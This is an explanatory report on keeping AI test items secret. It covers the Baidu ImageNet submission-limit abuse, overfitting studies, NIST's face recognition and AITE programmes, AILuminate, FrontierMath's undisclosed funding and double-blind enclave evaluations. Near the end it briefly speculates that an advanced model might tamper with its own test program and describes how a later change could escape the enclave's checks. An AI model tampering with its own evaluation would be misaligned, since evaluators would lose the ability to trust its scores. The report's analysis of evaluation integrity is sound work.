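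Private testing also gives developers data, because each version they enter collects more of the visitors' questions. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on the related test ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items scored by a language model, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The experiment still shows that a developer can train a model towards the style of a test without having its items. An authority that let vendors see many typical résumés from its pool would run the same risk.

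Singh and colleagues want every result published, including those of private versions, and a public limit on how many private versions a provider can test at once, such as three. Under LMArena's milder *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, if a provider tested more than ten versions in parallel before release, the published score is "provisional" until the released model has collected 2,000 fresh votes. That works because the Arena gets new questions for free. An authority with a fixed pool of résumés can't correct a lucky score this way until it pays for new items. If it offers vendors confidential trial runs, it should at least publish how many each vendor took.

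### Thirty accounts and a hidden test

The team that used sham accounts to enter results in ImageNet in 2015 came from the Chinese company Baidu. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team used at least 30 accounts to submit results at least 200 times, according to a notice to entrants (ImageNet, 2015). The limit was two submissions a week, or about 48 over the whole period. The team made more than 40 submissions in five days in March.

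Baidu's team claimed a record-low error rate of 4.58%. According to The Register (2015), Google had reached 4.8% and Microsoft 4.94%, so Baidu led Google by 0.22 percentage points. The organisers wrote that testing many similar versions could bring a "small but potentially significant advantage", since a team could pick the luckiest version and use the scores to decide what to work on next. Luck alone can produce a lead of nearly that size. On a test of 100,000 photographs, the luckiest of 200 unrelated systems, each with a true error rate of 4.8%, would appear about 0.19 points better than it was. Baidu's versions were probably close relatives that shared most of their errors, which would reduce the effect of luck but would not stop the team from using the scores to guide its research. In their notice, the organisers didn't estimate how much of the lead was false.

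The organisers said the team's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked it not to take part for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised to entrants in a message for exceeding the submission limit. Baidu held an inquiry and dismissed Wu, who then told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless. The organisers took more than five months to notice the irregularities, even though the contest was public, the limit was clear and the team's bursts of submissions were plainly abnormal.

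### Why ordinary competitors overfit so little

Two large studies from 2019 looked for adaptive overfitting where it would be expected and found very little. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle usually splits a test set at random into a public part, used for feedback, and a private part, used for final scores. If contestants have overfitted to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

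In the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the public and private test scores nearly always agreed closely. One contest drew 35,247 submissions with no visible harm to its public test. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gap was typically less than one percentage point. Small gaps occurred more often than chance would predict, and most often among those top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. Five contests had larger gaps, but all had other defects. One had not split its data at random, one had about 4,000 items that came from only seven people, and three had a public or private test of about 200 items or fewer. The researchers suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test that many people will use.

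In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two image tests that the field had been using for almost ten years. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and about the same years as the originals, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. For the smaller CIFAR-10, they collected 2,000 new images. They then ran a decade's worth of models on the old and new sets.

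Every model did worse on the new photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, far more than the margin of error of about one point. The pattern across models does not fit adaptive overfitting. Later models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so overfitting should have made them lose the most, but they lost slightly less than earlier models. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed, as these ImageNet results from Recht and colleagues show.

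| Model | Accuracy on old test | Accuracy on new test | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the new photographs, which were slightly harder despite their care in choosing them. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level. The study can't rule out overfitting that affected every model equally, because that wouldn't change the models' ranking. The Kaggle study mostly avoids this problem because a random split makes the public and private items equally hard.

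These results are compatible with the Baidu case and with the theoretical attacks, partly because of the sizes involved. Baidu led Google by 0.22 points, a negligible effect by the Kaggle study's standard. A lead that small doesn't matter to a researcher who wants to know whether image recognition is improving, but it is enough for a company that wants to announce a record. In the table, too, the top models were less than half a point apart and changed places, while the rest kept their ranks.

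Kaggle contestants and Baidu also had different incentives. Kaggle's final ranking depended on items that had given no feedback, so contestants who overfitted to the public scores hurt their own chances, whereas Baidu announced the same scores it had been tuning against. Ordinary engineers also try changes they expect to work, rather than submitting a thousand random variations and combining them by majority vote, and a change that really improves a product tends to raise its accuracy on old and new items alike. Many of the Kaggle tests were also very large. The contest with 35,247 submissions had almost 250,000 public items, and each score reveals very little about a test of that size.

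A résumé authority that used the same pool of test data to give feedback and issue certificates would give vendors the same incentives Baidu had. Neither study provides much evidence about contamination, because most of the models in them learned from training sets that the organisers had kept separate from the test. A modern language model, by contrast, learns from vast amounts of web text that may contain the test itself.

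### When a secret test measures the wrong thing

The Kaggle researchers concluded that differences between the test data and the real world may be a more pressing problem than reusing a test. In an extreme case, the score of the Deepfake Detection Challenge's winner fell from about 83% to about 57% on real users' videos. Random guessing would score 50% if half of the videos are fake.

The fall in rank, to 905th, matters more to a rating scheme than the fall in accuracy. Every model lost more than ten points on the new ImageNet photographs, but a buyer who had chosen the best model from the old ranking would still have had one of the best. A buyer who chose the top deepfake detector would have passed over about 900 better ones. McGregor and Hostetler use only this one entry. The typical entry may have lost less, because a winning entry has probably had some luck, but luck can't account for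 a loss of 26 points.

Scoring can also go wrong. While preparing their contamination study, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program for scoring MATH gave the benchmark's own reference solutions only about 70%, because it rejected correct answers. They worked with its developers to fix it. The error was far larger than any overfitting in the Kaggle contests, and the researchers found it because they could run the official answers through a public program. An authority that keeps its scoring secret as well as its test items should run the same check or have an outsider do it. Secrecy alone also does not make a test valid, because some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

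### A simulated market with public and private tests

Nobody has yet observed a real market before and after its tests became secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each company's product has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each of 13 benchmarks scores products on a weighted mix of these abilities, and each customer group's satisfaction depends on its own weighted mix.

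A simulation runs for 40 rounds, each representing one month. The companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, the evaluator publishes scores, and customers and funders respond. Over time the companies learn which abilities the benchmarks reward. Language models made the decisions for the companies, the regulator and the funders in one set of simulations, with ten runs for each secrecy policy, and fixed rules made them in another, with 50 runs for each.

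The researchers looked at the gap between a product's benchmark score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matches best. In the runs with language models, when all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap narrowed on ten and widened on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap on those three widened in every run. With fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

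The explanation is that the simulation represents secrecy by giving a private benchmark a somewhat different mix of abilities from its public version. Suppose a product rates 0.5 on knowledge and 0.8 on reasoning. A public medical test that is 90% knowledge and 10% reasoning would give it 0.53. If the private version is 60% knowledge and 40% reasoning, the same product scores 0.62, although doctors are no happier with it. The private version of Clinical Reasoning raised scores in this way because the companies had put more effort into reasoning than into knowledge. On most of the other benchmarks, the private version gave more weight to abilities in which the products were weaker, so scores fell closer to what customers experienced.

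The narrower gaps are therefore weak evidence that the products improved. In the runs with fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change came from the different scoring, and the researchers detected no effect on the products' abilities on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. When they made the benchmarks private but kept the mix of abilities the same, no benchmark moved consistently in either direction. The simulation doesn't model memorised items separately, so this result is not evidence that secrecy fails to prevent contamination.

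A secret test that differs from the material developers practise on can mislead an evaluation authority, although McGregor and Hostetler see the difference as an advantage. Suppose the published requirements for résumé software stress judging work experience, but the secret résumés happen to reward spotting keywords, which every vendor's product already does well. Scores would rise without making employers any better off.

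Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not as a prediction of any real market. They chose the benchmarks' weights themselves and defined satisfaction by a formula they have not checked against real users' reports. They repeated the main result with language models from two companies, but all the versions share the same scoring rules, so the agreement can't show that the rules are realistic. Which gaps widen also depends on the set-up. When the market started with a benchmark of professional expertise, the gaps for Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the runs with fixed rules. When the researchers counted only customers who care most about safety, the gaps for four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening.

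## Organisations that already test AI on withheld data

Several organisations already test AI on data that its developers are not supposed to see. The US government has long done this for face recognition, and in 2026 it opened a similar programme for AI models generally. The prototype that Chadda and colleagues built in 2024, an industry group's safety test for chatbots and a mathematics benchmark all divide the work of testing differently. One of the companies tested on the mathematics benchmark was found to have most of the answers.

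### Face recognition at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares face recognition software using photographs from other agencies, which it does not give to developers. For one study, NIST told Scientific American, the FBI provided mugshots and the State Department visa photographs. NIST also used pictures from border crossings and applications for immigration benefits. Governments buy the software to use on photographs like these, so the test largely avoids the mismatch between test data and real use that spoiled the Deepfake Detection Challenge.

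NIST used to hold its face recognition test every two to four years. In 2017 it began to accept software at any time because companies were asking for more frequent results, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Continuous testing also gives developers more chances to adapt to the scores. NIST accepts one submission from each developer every four months, partly to slow tuning to the test data and partly to save computing time (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*). It has since renamed the test the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation but kept the limit.

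The limit allows 30 submissions in ten years. On a yes-or-no test of 10,000 items, 30 exact scores would let the coin-tossing developer gain about 1.7 points by majority vote. On a million items, the gain would be less than 0.2 points. These figures are only a rough guide because face recognition is scored somewhat differently, but NIST's collections are very large. A study it published in 2019 used more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. Most developers also submit far fewer programs than the limit allows. Between 2017 and September 2022, 296 developers submitted 814 programs for checking one face against another, an average of fewer than three each, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*. With so much data and so few submissions, NIST can publish error rates for separate population groups and types of image. Publishing that much detail would make a smaller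 test unreliable much sooner.

Developers send NIST a compiled program, encrypted and signed. NIST first runs it on a few sample images to confirm that it gives the same output as on the developer's own machine. Those images need not resemble the real test, so they are of little use for practice. NIST then runs the full test on its own computers. The program may not learn from the test photographs or contact any outside server. Grother and colleagues warn that if it tries to contact one, NIST will stop all of that organisation's tests and delete its reports, and may disclose the violation. This arrangement lets NIST test the program without giving the developer the photographs or needing the source code. Developers still have to trust NIST, which promises to protect the software as confidential business information.

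NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) rules out anonymous entries. NIST publishes every result under the developer's name, and a developer can withdraw only until NIST receives the software. A company therefore cannot have 27 versions tested privately and publish only the best result, as it could on Chatbot Arena. The main results page lists only each developer's two latest versions, but older reports stay in an archive. Applicants also have to sign a paper form, attach business cards and write from a company email address. These requirements would have made Baidu's 30 accounts harder to set up, although a company with real subsidiaries could still enter several times.

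The agreement has one large gap for anyone who wants to use the results as a certificate, because the software a developer submits need not be on sale or in use anywhere. A company could enter a version prepared specially for the test and sell another. NIST does not claim to certify products, and companies that quote their results must add that NIST does not endorse them. The results are still useful in marketing. In August 2026, for example, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its top performance in the test reaffirmed its leadership in the field.

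Published results also help to expose false advertising. In 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its face recognition software was among the most accurate on the market and had no gender or racial bias. FTC commissioner Ferguson wrote that the software was not among the hundred best that NIST had tested. Without a test of the whole market, the agency would have found it harder to show where IntelliVision ranked.

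In its 2019 study, NIST measured how accuracy differed between demographic groups for nearly 200 programs from nearly 100 developers. An auditor starting from nothing would have had to negotiate with each developer. The study also supports testing a whole market because it fits McGregor and Hostetler's argument that an evaluator who already has the infrastructure can test one more product cheaply, although NIST has had to maintain the photographs and computers for years.

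Public money pays for the programme, and developers entered a related test, NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), free of charge. NIST therefore depends on Congress for money rather than on the companies it ranks. It halted the tests from early August to 8 September 2025 to update its computers and photographs, as Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* reports. Within weeks, the federal government shutdown forced it to suspend them again. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*, NIST processed no submissions and answered no inquiries during the shutdown, so companies that timed their product launches to new results lost one of their main benchmarks.

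Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* describes a more lasting complaint, that NIST used pictures of people who had not consented, including mugshots taken before trial and images from child-exploitation investigations. NIST answered that it had used other agencies' data in accordance with the rules for protecting human subjects. A résumé authority would face the same objection, because realistic test data usually comes from real people, and an applicant can't easily find out whether a secret collection includes their résumé.

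### NIST's programme for AI models

In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies the same idea to many kinds of task. Data providers supply a dataset that nobody else has and a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do the task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. An employers' association could in principle supply old résumés and have NIST run every willing vendor's software on them.

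According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, anyone may take part if they sign the participation agreement, follow the evaluation plan and have a model that works with the programme's software interface. NIST treats both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for unclassified material that still needs protection. It posts the results under the submitting organisation's name and, in its *AITE Overview*, promises a general report at least once a year.

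The road map from NIST (2026) has four phases but no dates after the launch. In the first phase, NIST accepts very few outside tests and models, and practises working with their owners. It plans to accept a small number and try out more kinds of task in the second phase, accept a large number in the third, and grow continuously in the fourth. NIST aims for a fully automated system with hundreds of tests. It tests models in order of arrival, as capacity allows.

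The programme opened with three tasks, all of which require a model to interpret images:

- **Quantum dots.** These are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. The model sees part of a diagram of a device's electrical response and gives the probability that it shows no dot, one dot or two.
- **Human genetics.** The model sees a picture of sequencing data for a small stretch of the genome and a list of variants, places where the DNA differs from a reference. It has to decide whether the whole list is correct.
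- **Public safety.** The model sees three frames from a video and decides whether they show an emergency or similar event.

By mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for only one model, an unnamed open-source example from late 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests. The last column below gives the score, calculated from NIST's scoring formulas, that a program would get if it always returned the same answer, whatever the images showed.

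| Task | Test items | Example model | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 images | 0.27 | at most 0.22 |
| Human genetics | 10,000 images | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Public safety | 3,000 sets of three frames | 0.069 | 0.01 or 1, depending on the scale |

On two of the tests, the example model did worse than a program that did not use the images. For quantum dots, NIST averages the squared errors of the three probabilities. If the right answer is "one dot", a program that gives each possibility a probability of one third has squared errors of 1/9, 4/9 and 1/9, which average 0.22. The example model's margin of error runs from 0.24 to 0.30, entirely above that score, so chance does not explain its result. For genetics, NIST averages the rate of missed errors and the rate of false alarms. A program that approves every list misses all the errors but raises no false alarms, so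 it scores 0.50. The example model scored 0.56, and reversing each of its answers would have improved its score to 0.44.

The public safety score is harder to interpret. NIST counts a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed event and assumes that a real event occurs in 1% of cases, which gives

cost = 0.01 × miss rate + 19.8 × false-alarm rate

A program that never raises the alarm has a cost of 0.01, which ranks it above a program that catches every event but raises a false alarm in one uneventful case in a thousand, at a cost of about 0.02. Few emergency services would agree with that ranking. NIST's specification also describes a second scale, which divides the cost by 0.01, and the results page does not show which scale it uses. The example model did about seven times worse than a program that never raises the alarm if its score is on the first scale, but very well if it is on the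 second, with no false alarms and about 7% of events missed.

The example model's results show that a score can be secure and precise but still easy to misread, though one model is little evidence of how the programme will work with outside companies. Showing a baseline next to each score would help, as would asking emergency dispatchers how they weigh a false alarm against a missed event. The videos are scripted, so a good score might not carry over to real emergencies. NIST warns that results on its few tasks should not be expected to resemble results on new ones, and that they are not an endorsement of any product.

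The road map also sets no limit on how often a developer may submit, although the queue will slow submissions. This matters for the quantum dot test because it has only 641 items. If it were a yes-or-no test, a developer given 30 exact scores could use majority voting to raise its score by about 7 points without improving its system, compared with 1.7 points on a test of 10,000 items. NIST's face recognition programme already has a suitable rule.

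### The 2024 prototype

Chadda and three co-authors built and released open-source software that an evaluation authority might use. Two of the four worked at IQT Labs, part of a non-profit investor that serves US national security agencies, and the other two were McGregor and Hostetler. They wanted to turn IQT Labs' audit of RoBERTa and related language models into a test open to anyone's model.

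A developer uploads a packaged model or picks one from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. An auditor writes a test and attaches a protected dataset. The platform runs the model on the data without giving the model's owner access to the data, then combines the raw results into a report. The report is dated, so if the developer changes the model, the authority can run the test again and compare the two versions. Automation matters because models spread quickly. People downloaded the four models in the original audit about 27 million times in one month of 2023.

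The demonstration tested named entity recognition, the task of finding names in text and labelling what they refer to. In a sentence about AlexNet and Alex Krizhevsky, for example, the software should label the first as a product and the second as a person. The secret data was a set of personal names common in different languages, so the test would show whether a model recognised names from one language much better than names from another. Chadda and colleagues ran it on three models from Hugging Face and published a report comparing them without revealing the names.

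Three incidents on Facebook prompted this choice. An anti-spam filter blocked legitimate posts about COVID-19 from news outlets, automated moderation flagged the name of Plymouth Hoe, an English landmark, as offensive, and the platform failed to flag propaganda for the militant group al-Shabaab in Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili. Chadda and colleagues thought faulty name recognition was probably involved in all three, but could not confirm this without access to Facebook's systems.

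The test does not fully match these incidents, because they involved the names of news outlets, a landmark and an organisation, while the secret dataset contained names of people. A model could recognise personal names equally well in every language and still mishandle "Plymouth Hoe". The paper proposes to keep adding tests. After the al-Shabaab failure, for example, the team responsible for fixing it would collect posts that the system should have flagged and upload them as a new protected dataset.

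That plan would make the authority's collection grow with experience, and companies could learn from one another's failures. However, the team fixing the system would probably work for its developer, so the company would have written the items for its own next test. Nobody could tell from a better score whether it had solved the problem or just trained on those posts. The dataset would still be a fair test of other companies' products, but to test the company that supplied it, the authority would need new posts from another source.

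Chadda and colleagues also tried the platform on six image classifiers, measuring how accuracy fell as the pictures became more blurred. That trial showed that the software could handle another kind of model, but it did not test secrecy, because the method for corrupting the images was published. Neither trial involved a company with money at stake, and the researchers leave open who would pay to run the service.

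### AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety test for chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium whose members include AI companies. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, including McGregor, 2025) describes its first full version. The test uses prompts designed to draw out dangerous or otherwise unacceptable answers in 12 categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crime, sex-related crime, the sexual exploitation of children, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide or self-harm. The other seven are non-violent crime, hate, defamation, breaches of privacy, violations of intellectual property, sexual content, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or law.

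MLCommons wrote about 24,000 prompts for the English version and split them in half. Developers can practise on one half, and MLCommons reserves the other for official tests. The two halves come from the same source, unlike McGregor and Hostetler's deliberately different practice set. The shared source makes practice more useful, but also makes it easier to train a chatbot to suit the prompts' style. It also lets MLCommons compare a chatbot's results on the two halves directly. If a chatbot does much better on the practice prompts, its developer has probably overfitted to them.

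Other AI models judge whether each answer breaks the published rules. A system's grade then depends on how its share of bad answers compares with that of a reference, which MLCommons makes by combining the results of the two safest small open models it has tested. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines five grades:

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
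| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |

This avoids the need to defend a threshold, a problem that troubled Chadda and colleagues, because "Good" means only that a system is about as safe as its competitors. But a change of reference can change the grade of an unchanged product. If 1% of the reference's answers break the rules, a chatbot that breaks them in 1.2% of its answers is Good. If a safer reference with a rate of 0.5% replaces it, the same chatbot is only Fair. Buyers who want to know whether a product is safe enough for their own use need the actual percentage.

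"Excellent" is the only grade with a fixed limit. To earn it on 12,000 reserved prompts, a chatbot may give at most 11 bad answers. If the prompts are spread evenly over the 12 categories, each category has 1,000, and a single bad answer loses the grade for that category. A judge that wrongly marked one harmless answer in 500 as bad would keep even a perfectly safe chatbot from an overall grade of Excellent. MLCommons acknowledges that automatic judging adds noise to the results, and Ghosh and colleagues list the judges' uncertainty among the test's limitations.

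The test also covers only conversations of one prompt and one answer, although a user might get a harmful answer by asking several innocent-looking questions in a row. The prompts represent users who have bad intentions or intend self-harm, and who have no more than moderate knowledge. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to judge, but real users' requests are often neither. MLCommons therefore states that a good grade means only that the test has not found a critical weakness, not that the system is safe.

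MLCommons chooses which systems to test according to public interest, but developers can refuse. On one of its results pages, three systems have grades. Mistral Large with added moderation got "Very Good", and two smaller models, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini, got "Good". Another three, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, appear only in a list of systems whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Developers that expect a poor grade have the most reason to refuse, so the published grades probably make the market look safer than it is. The list at least lets buyers take the missing results into account. NIST's face recognition test is stricter with companies that enter, but those that never enter do not appear at all.

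### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote new problems, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them off the internet so that models could not learn the answers in training. At the time, the best models solved less than 2%. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

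Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until around the time of that announcement. In January 2025, after public criticism, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, confirmed that OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. A contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing the partnership earlier, and many of the mathematicians had written their problems without knowing about OpenAI's involvement. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for permission to tell them. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

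Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. As a safeguard, Epoch AI set aside about 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it had, o3 or a later model should do noticeably worse on these 50 than on the rest.

With so few problems, this check can detect only serious cheating. For a model that truly solves a quarter of the problems, the score on 50 has a margin of error of 12 points, and it would have to differ from the score on the other 250 by more than about 13 points to stand out from chance. OpenAI would still have the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them. Keeping the questions secret as well would have been safer.

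Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The released version of o3 solved only about 10% of them when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but that is weak evidence of cheating because OpenAI had tested a different model in December. Epoch AI also pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Trust in the result still suffered, because outsiders could not tell how much of o3's lead came from mathematical ability and had not known that they had reason to question it.

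### Who is kept from the items, and who could be favoured

The programmes differ most in who owns the test items and where the model runs.

| Programme | Owner of the items | Who runs the model | What is public | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition | Government agencies | NIST, on its own computers | All results, with developers' names | US government |
| AITE | NIST and outside data providers | NIST, in a closed test environment | Scores, margins of error and names | US government |
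| 2024 prototype | The authority or whoever wrote the test | The authority's platform | A summary report | Undecided |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | MLCommons, in some cases through the provider's servers | Grades, practice prompts and names of those who refused | A consortium that includes AI companies |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI, for the 300 problems it commissioned | Epoch AI or the developer | Scores and a few sample problems | OpenAI |

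NIST's face recognition programme gives the best protection against both favouritism and training on the test items. No developer gets the photographs, and the agencies that supply them have a reason to want an honest ranking because they use this kind of software. AITE should prevent training on the test items equally well if models stay inside NIST's test environment. Its protection against favouritism depends on who supplies the data. A company that supplied a dataset and also entered a model would be in the same position as OpenAI, so NIST would have to bar it from that test or at least mark its score.

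OpenAI, the company most closely connected to FrontierMath, was the only AI developer with access to its withheld problems. Keeping them secret stopped other developers from training on them by accident, which is an advantage over a public benchmark. But it also meant that only OpenAI could practise on them, which made comparisons between companies less fair. If Epoch AI had published all 300 problems, the benchmark would soon have been contaminated, but no company would have had special access. An authority that sells early access to its test items, or lets a sponsor own them, also makes comparisons less fair, however carefully it guards the items from outsiders.

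AILuminate has a published rulebook and fixed formulas for its grades, which leave MLCommons little room to favour a member. It is less well protected against providers training on the reserved prompts. When a chatbot runs on its provider's servers, the provider could record the prompts. A contract can forbid this, but MLCommons would struggle to detect a breach. The provider could avoid the problem by handing over the model, as developers do in NIST's face recognition test, but a large commercial language model is among its owner's most valuable secrets. A 2026 trial used AILuminate prompts to test whether secure hardware could keep both the prompts and the model private.

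## Testing inside secure hardware: the 2026 double-blind trial

As with AILuminate, if a chatbot runs on its provider's servers, the provider can record the test questions. To run the model elsewhere, the evaluator would need its weights, also called parameters. The weights of most commercial models are unpublished, so either the evaluator has to risk exposing its questions or the developer has to risk exposing the weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Google and two evaluators tried to avoid both risks by running the test inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor that encrypts what it holds in memory.

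Bucknall and colleagues describe the privacy problem as mutual when each side needs something the other wants to hide. An evaluator may need the weights, or at least proof of which version it is testing. A developer has no real need to read the test questions, but it wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits. The easiest way to check is to watch the evaluator's queries, which reveals the questions.

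Evaluators have little bargaining power because testing is mostly voluntary and a developer can decline if it dislikes the terms. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading commercial model's weights solely to protect a benchmark.

### Contracts and no-logging promises

The usual remedy is a contract in which the developer promises not to keep or use the questions. Some providers also offer certain customers "zero data retention". *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the trial, says that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. That may be true, but evaluators have to take it on trust. Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether developers apply zero retention to outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify it.

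A contract is hard to enforce and does little to prevent accidents. An engineer who adds old server logs to a training set may not know that some of them contain test questions.

The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, plan for leaks by keeping one set of puzzles fully private and using a separate "semi-private" set for models they can reach only through a company's interface. They tested OpenAI's o3 only on the semi-private set. This limits the damage from a leak, but it also means that the commercial models most people use are never tested on the best-protected puzzles. In other fields, where the questions concern weapons or hacking, a leak would itself be dangerous.

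Bucknall and colleagues also consider a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' secrets, much as NIST does for face recognition. An evaluation authority could do the same for résumé software if vendors were willing to hand over their programs, but developers of large language models would probably be more reluctant.

In theory, cryptography could remove the need to trust anybody by letting a computer work on data that stays encrypted throughout. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review by the security firm NCC Group, explains why this is still impractical. Such methods can now handle simple tasks like producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. Enclaves are much faster because the chip decrypts the data before working on it, so users have to trust the chip.

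### How a secure enclave works

A company that rents a computer in the cloud normally has to trust the computer's owner not to read what is in memory, and not to run different software from what the company ordered and send back invented results. An enclave is meant to prevent the owner from doing either.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Every time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. No software can read this key, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. If the cloud company's staff removed the memory and examined it, they would find only encrypted data.

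To show what it is running, the enclave takes a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes. The firmware hashes the operating system before starting it, and so on up to the program that does the actual work. The chip then signs the list of hashes, and this signed list is called the attestation.

The user first sends a random number, which the chip includes in the attestation so that nobody can pass off an old one as new. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The user encrypts data with this key before sending it, so only that enclave can decrypt it.

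A hash shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does. The software should therefore be open source and have a reproducible build, meaning the same source code always produces exactly the same file. An evaluator can then build the program, or ask someone it trusts to build it, and compare its hash with the enclave's. One honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

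The lowest layers are an exception because the processor's firmware is secret, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for it. Trask and colleagues point out that every customer gets the same firmware, so the cloud company can't target one customer with a special version.

A program that matches its source code could still copy the test questions and send them out, and an administrator might log in after the attestation and change the code. The enclave therefore runs a modified operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and its programs can send out little or nothing. Trask and colleagues speculate that if an advanced model tampered with its own test program, the hashes would stop matching and the machine would halt. That seems too hopeful, because by their own account the enclave measures each layer as it loads, so a later change might go unnoticed.

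### The double-blind procedure

Cloud customers normally use an enclave to protect their data from the cloud company. In a double-blind evaluation, the enclave also has to protect two users from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both read a short program, check by attestation that the enclave is running it, and upload their balances. The program reports who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down.

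An AI evaluation is harder because some of the code is secret too. Google doesn't want outsiders to read the code that runs Gemini, and an evaluator may want to hide its grading method. But if neither side can read the other's code, neither can be sure that the code won't steal its data.

AI programs consist largely of calls to functions in public software libraries, and the proposed solution relies on this. Calling a function that adds two arrays of numbers, for example, reveals nothing about a particular model. Some library functions can send data over a network, but many can't. A developer may therefore black out parts of its code if software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't pass on the test questions, without learning how the model works.

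The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives that side one privilege, which is the power to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides request an attestation and compare the hashes with the ones they expect.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its model or test, with the right format but invented contents. The other side uses the mock to write and try out its code.
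4. Each side uploads its real model or test, along with its code, which it may have partly blacked out.
5. Each side reviews the other's code and the enclave's confirmation that the hidden parts use only permitted functions. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they have agreed should receive it.
7. The enclave shuts down, which destroys its temporary memory key.

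PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, handles the uploads and approvals. The procedure protects the test items themselves, but scores still reveal a little about them, so the authority would have to limit submissions as before.

### From the 2024 rehearsal to the 2026 trial

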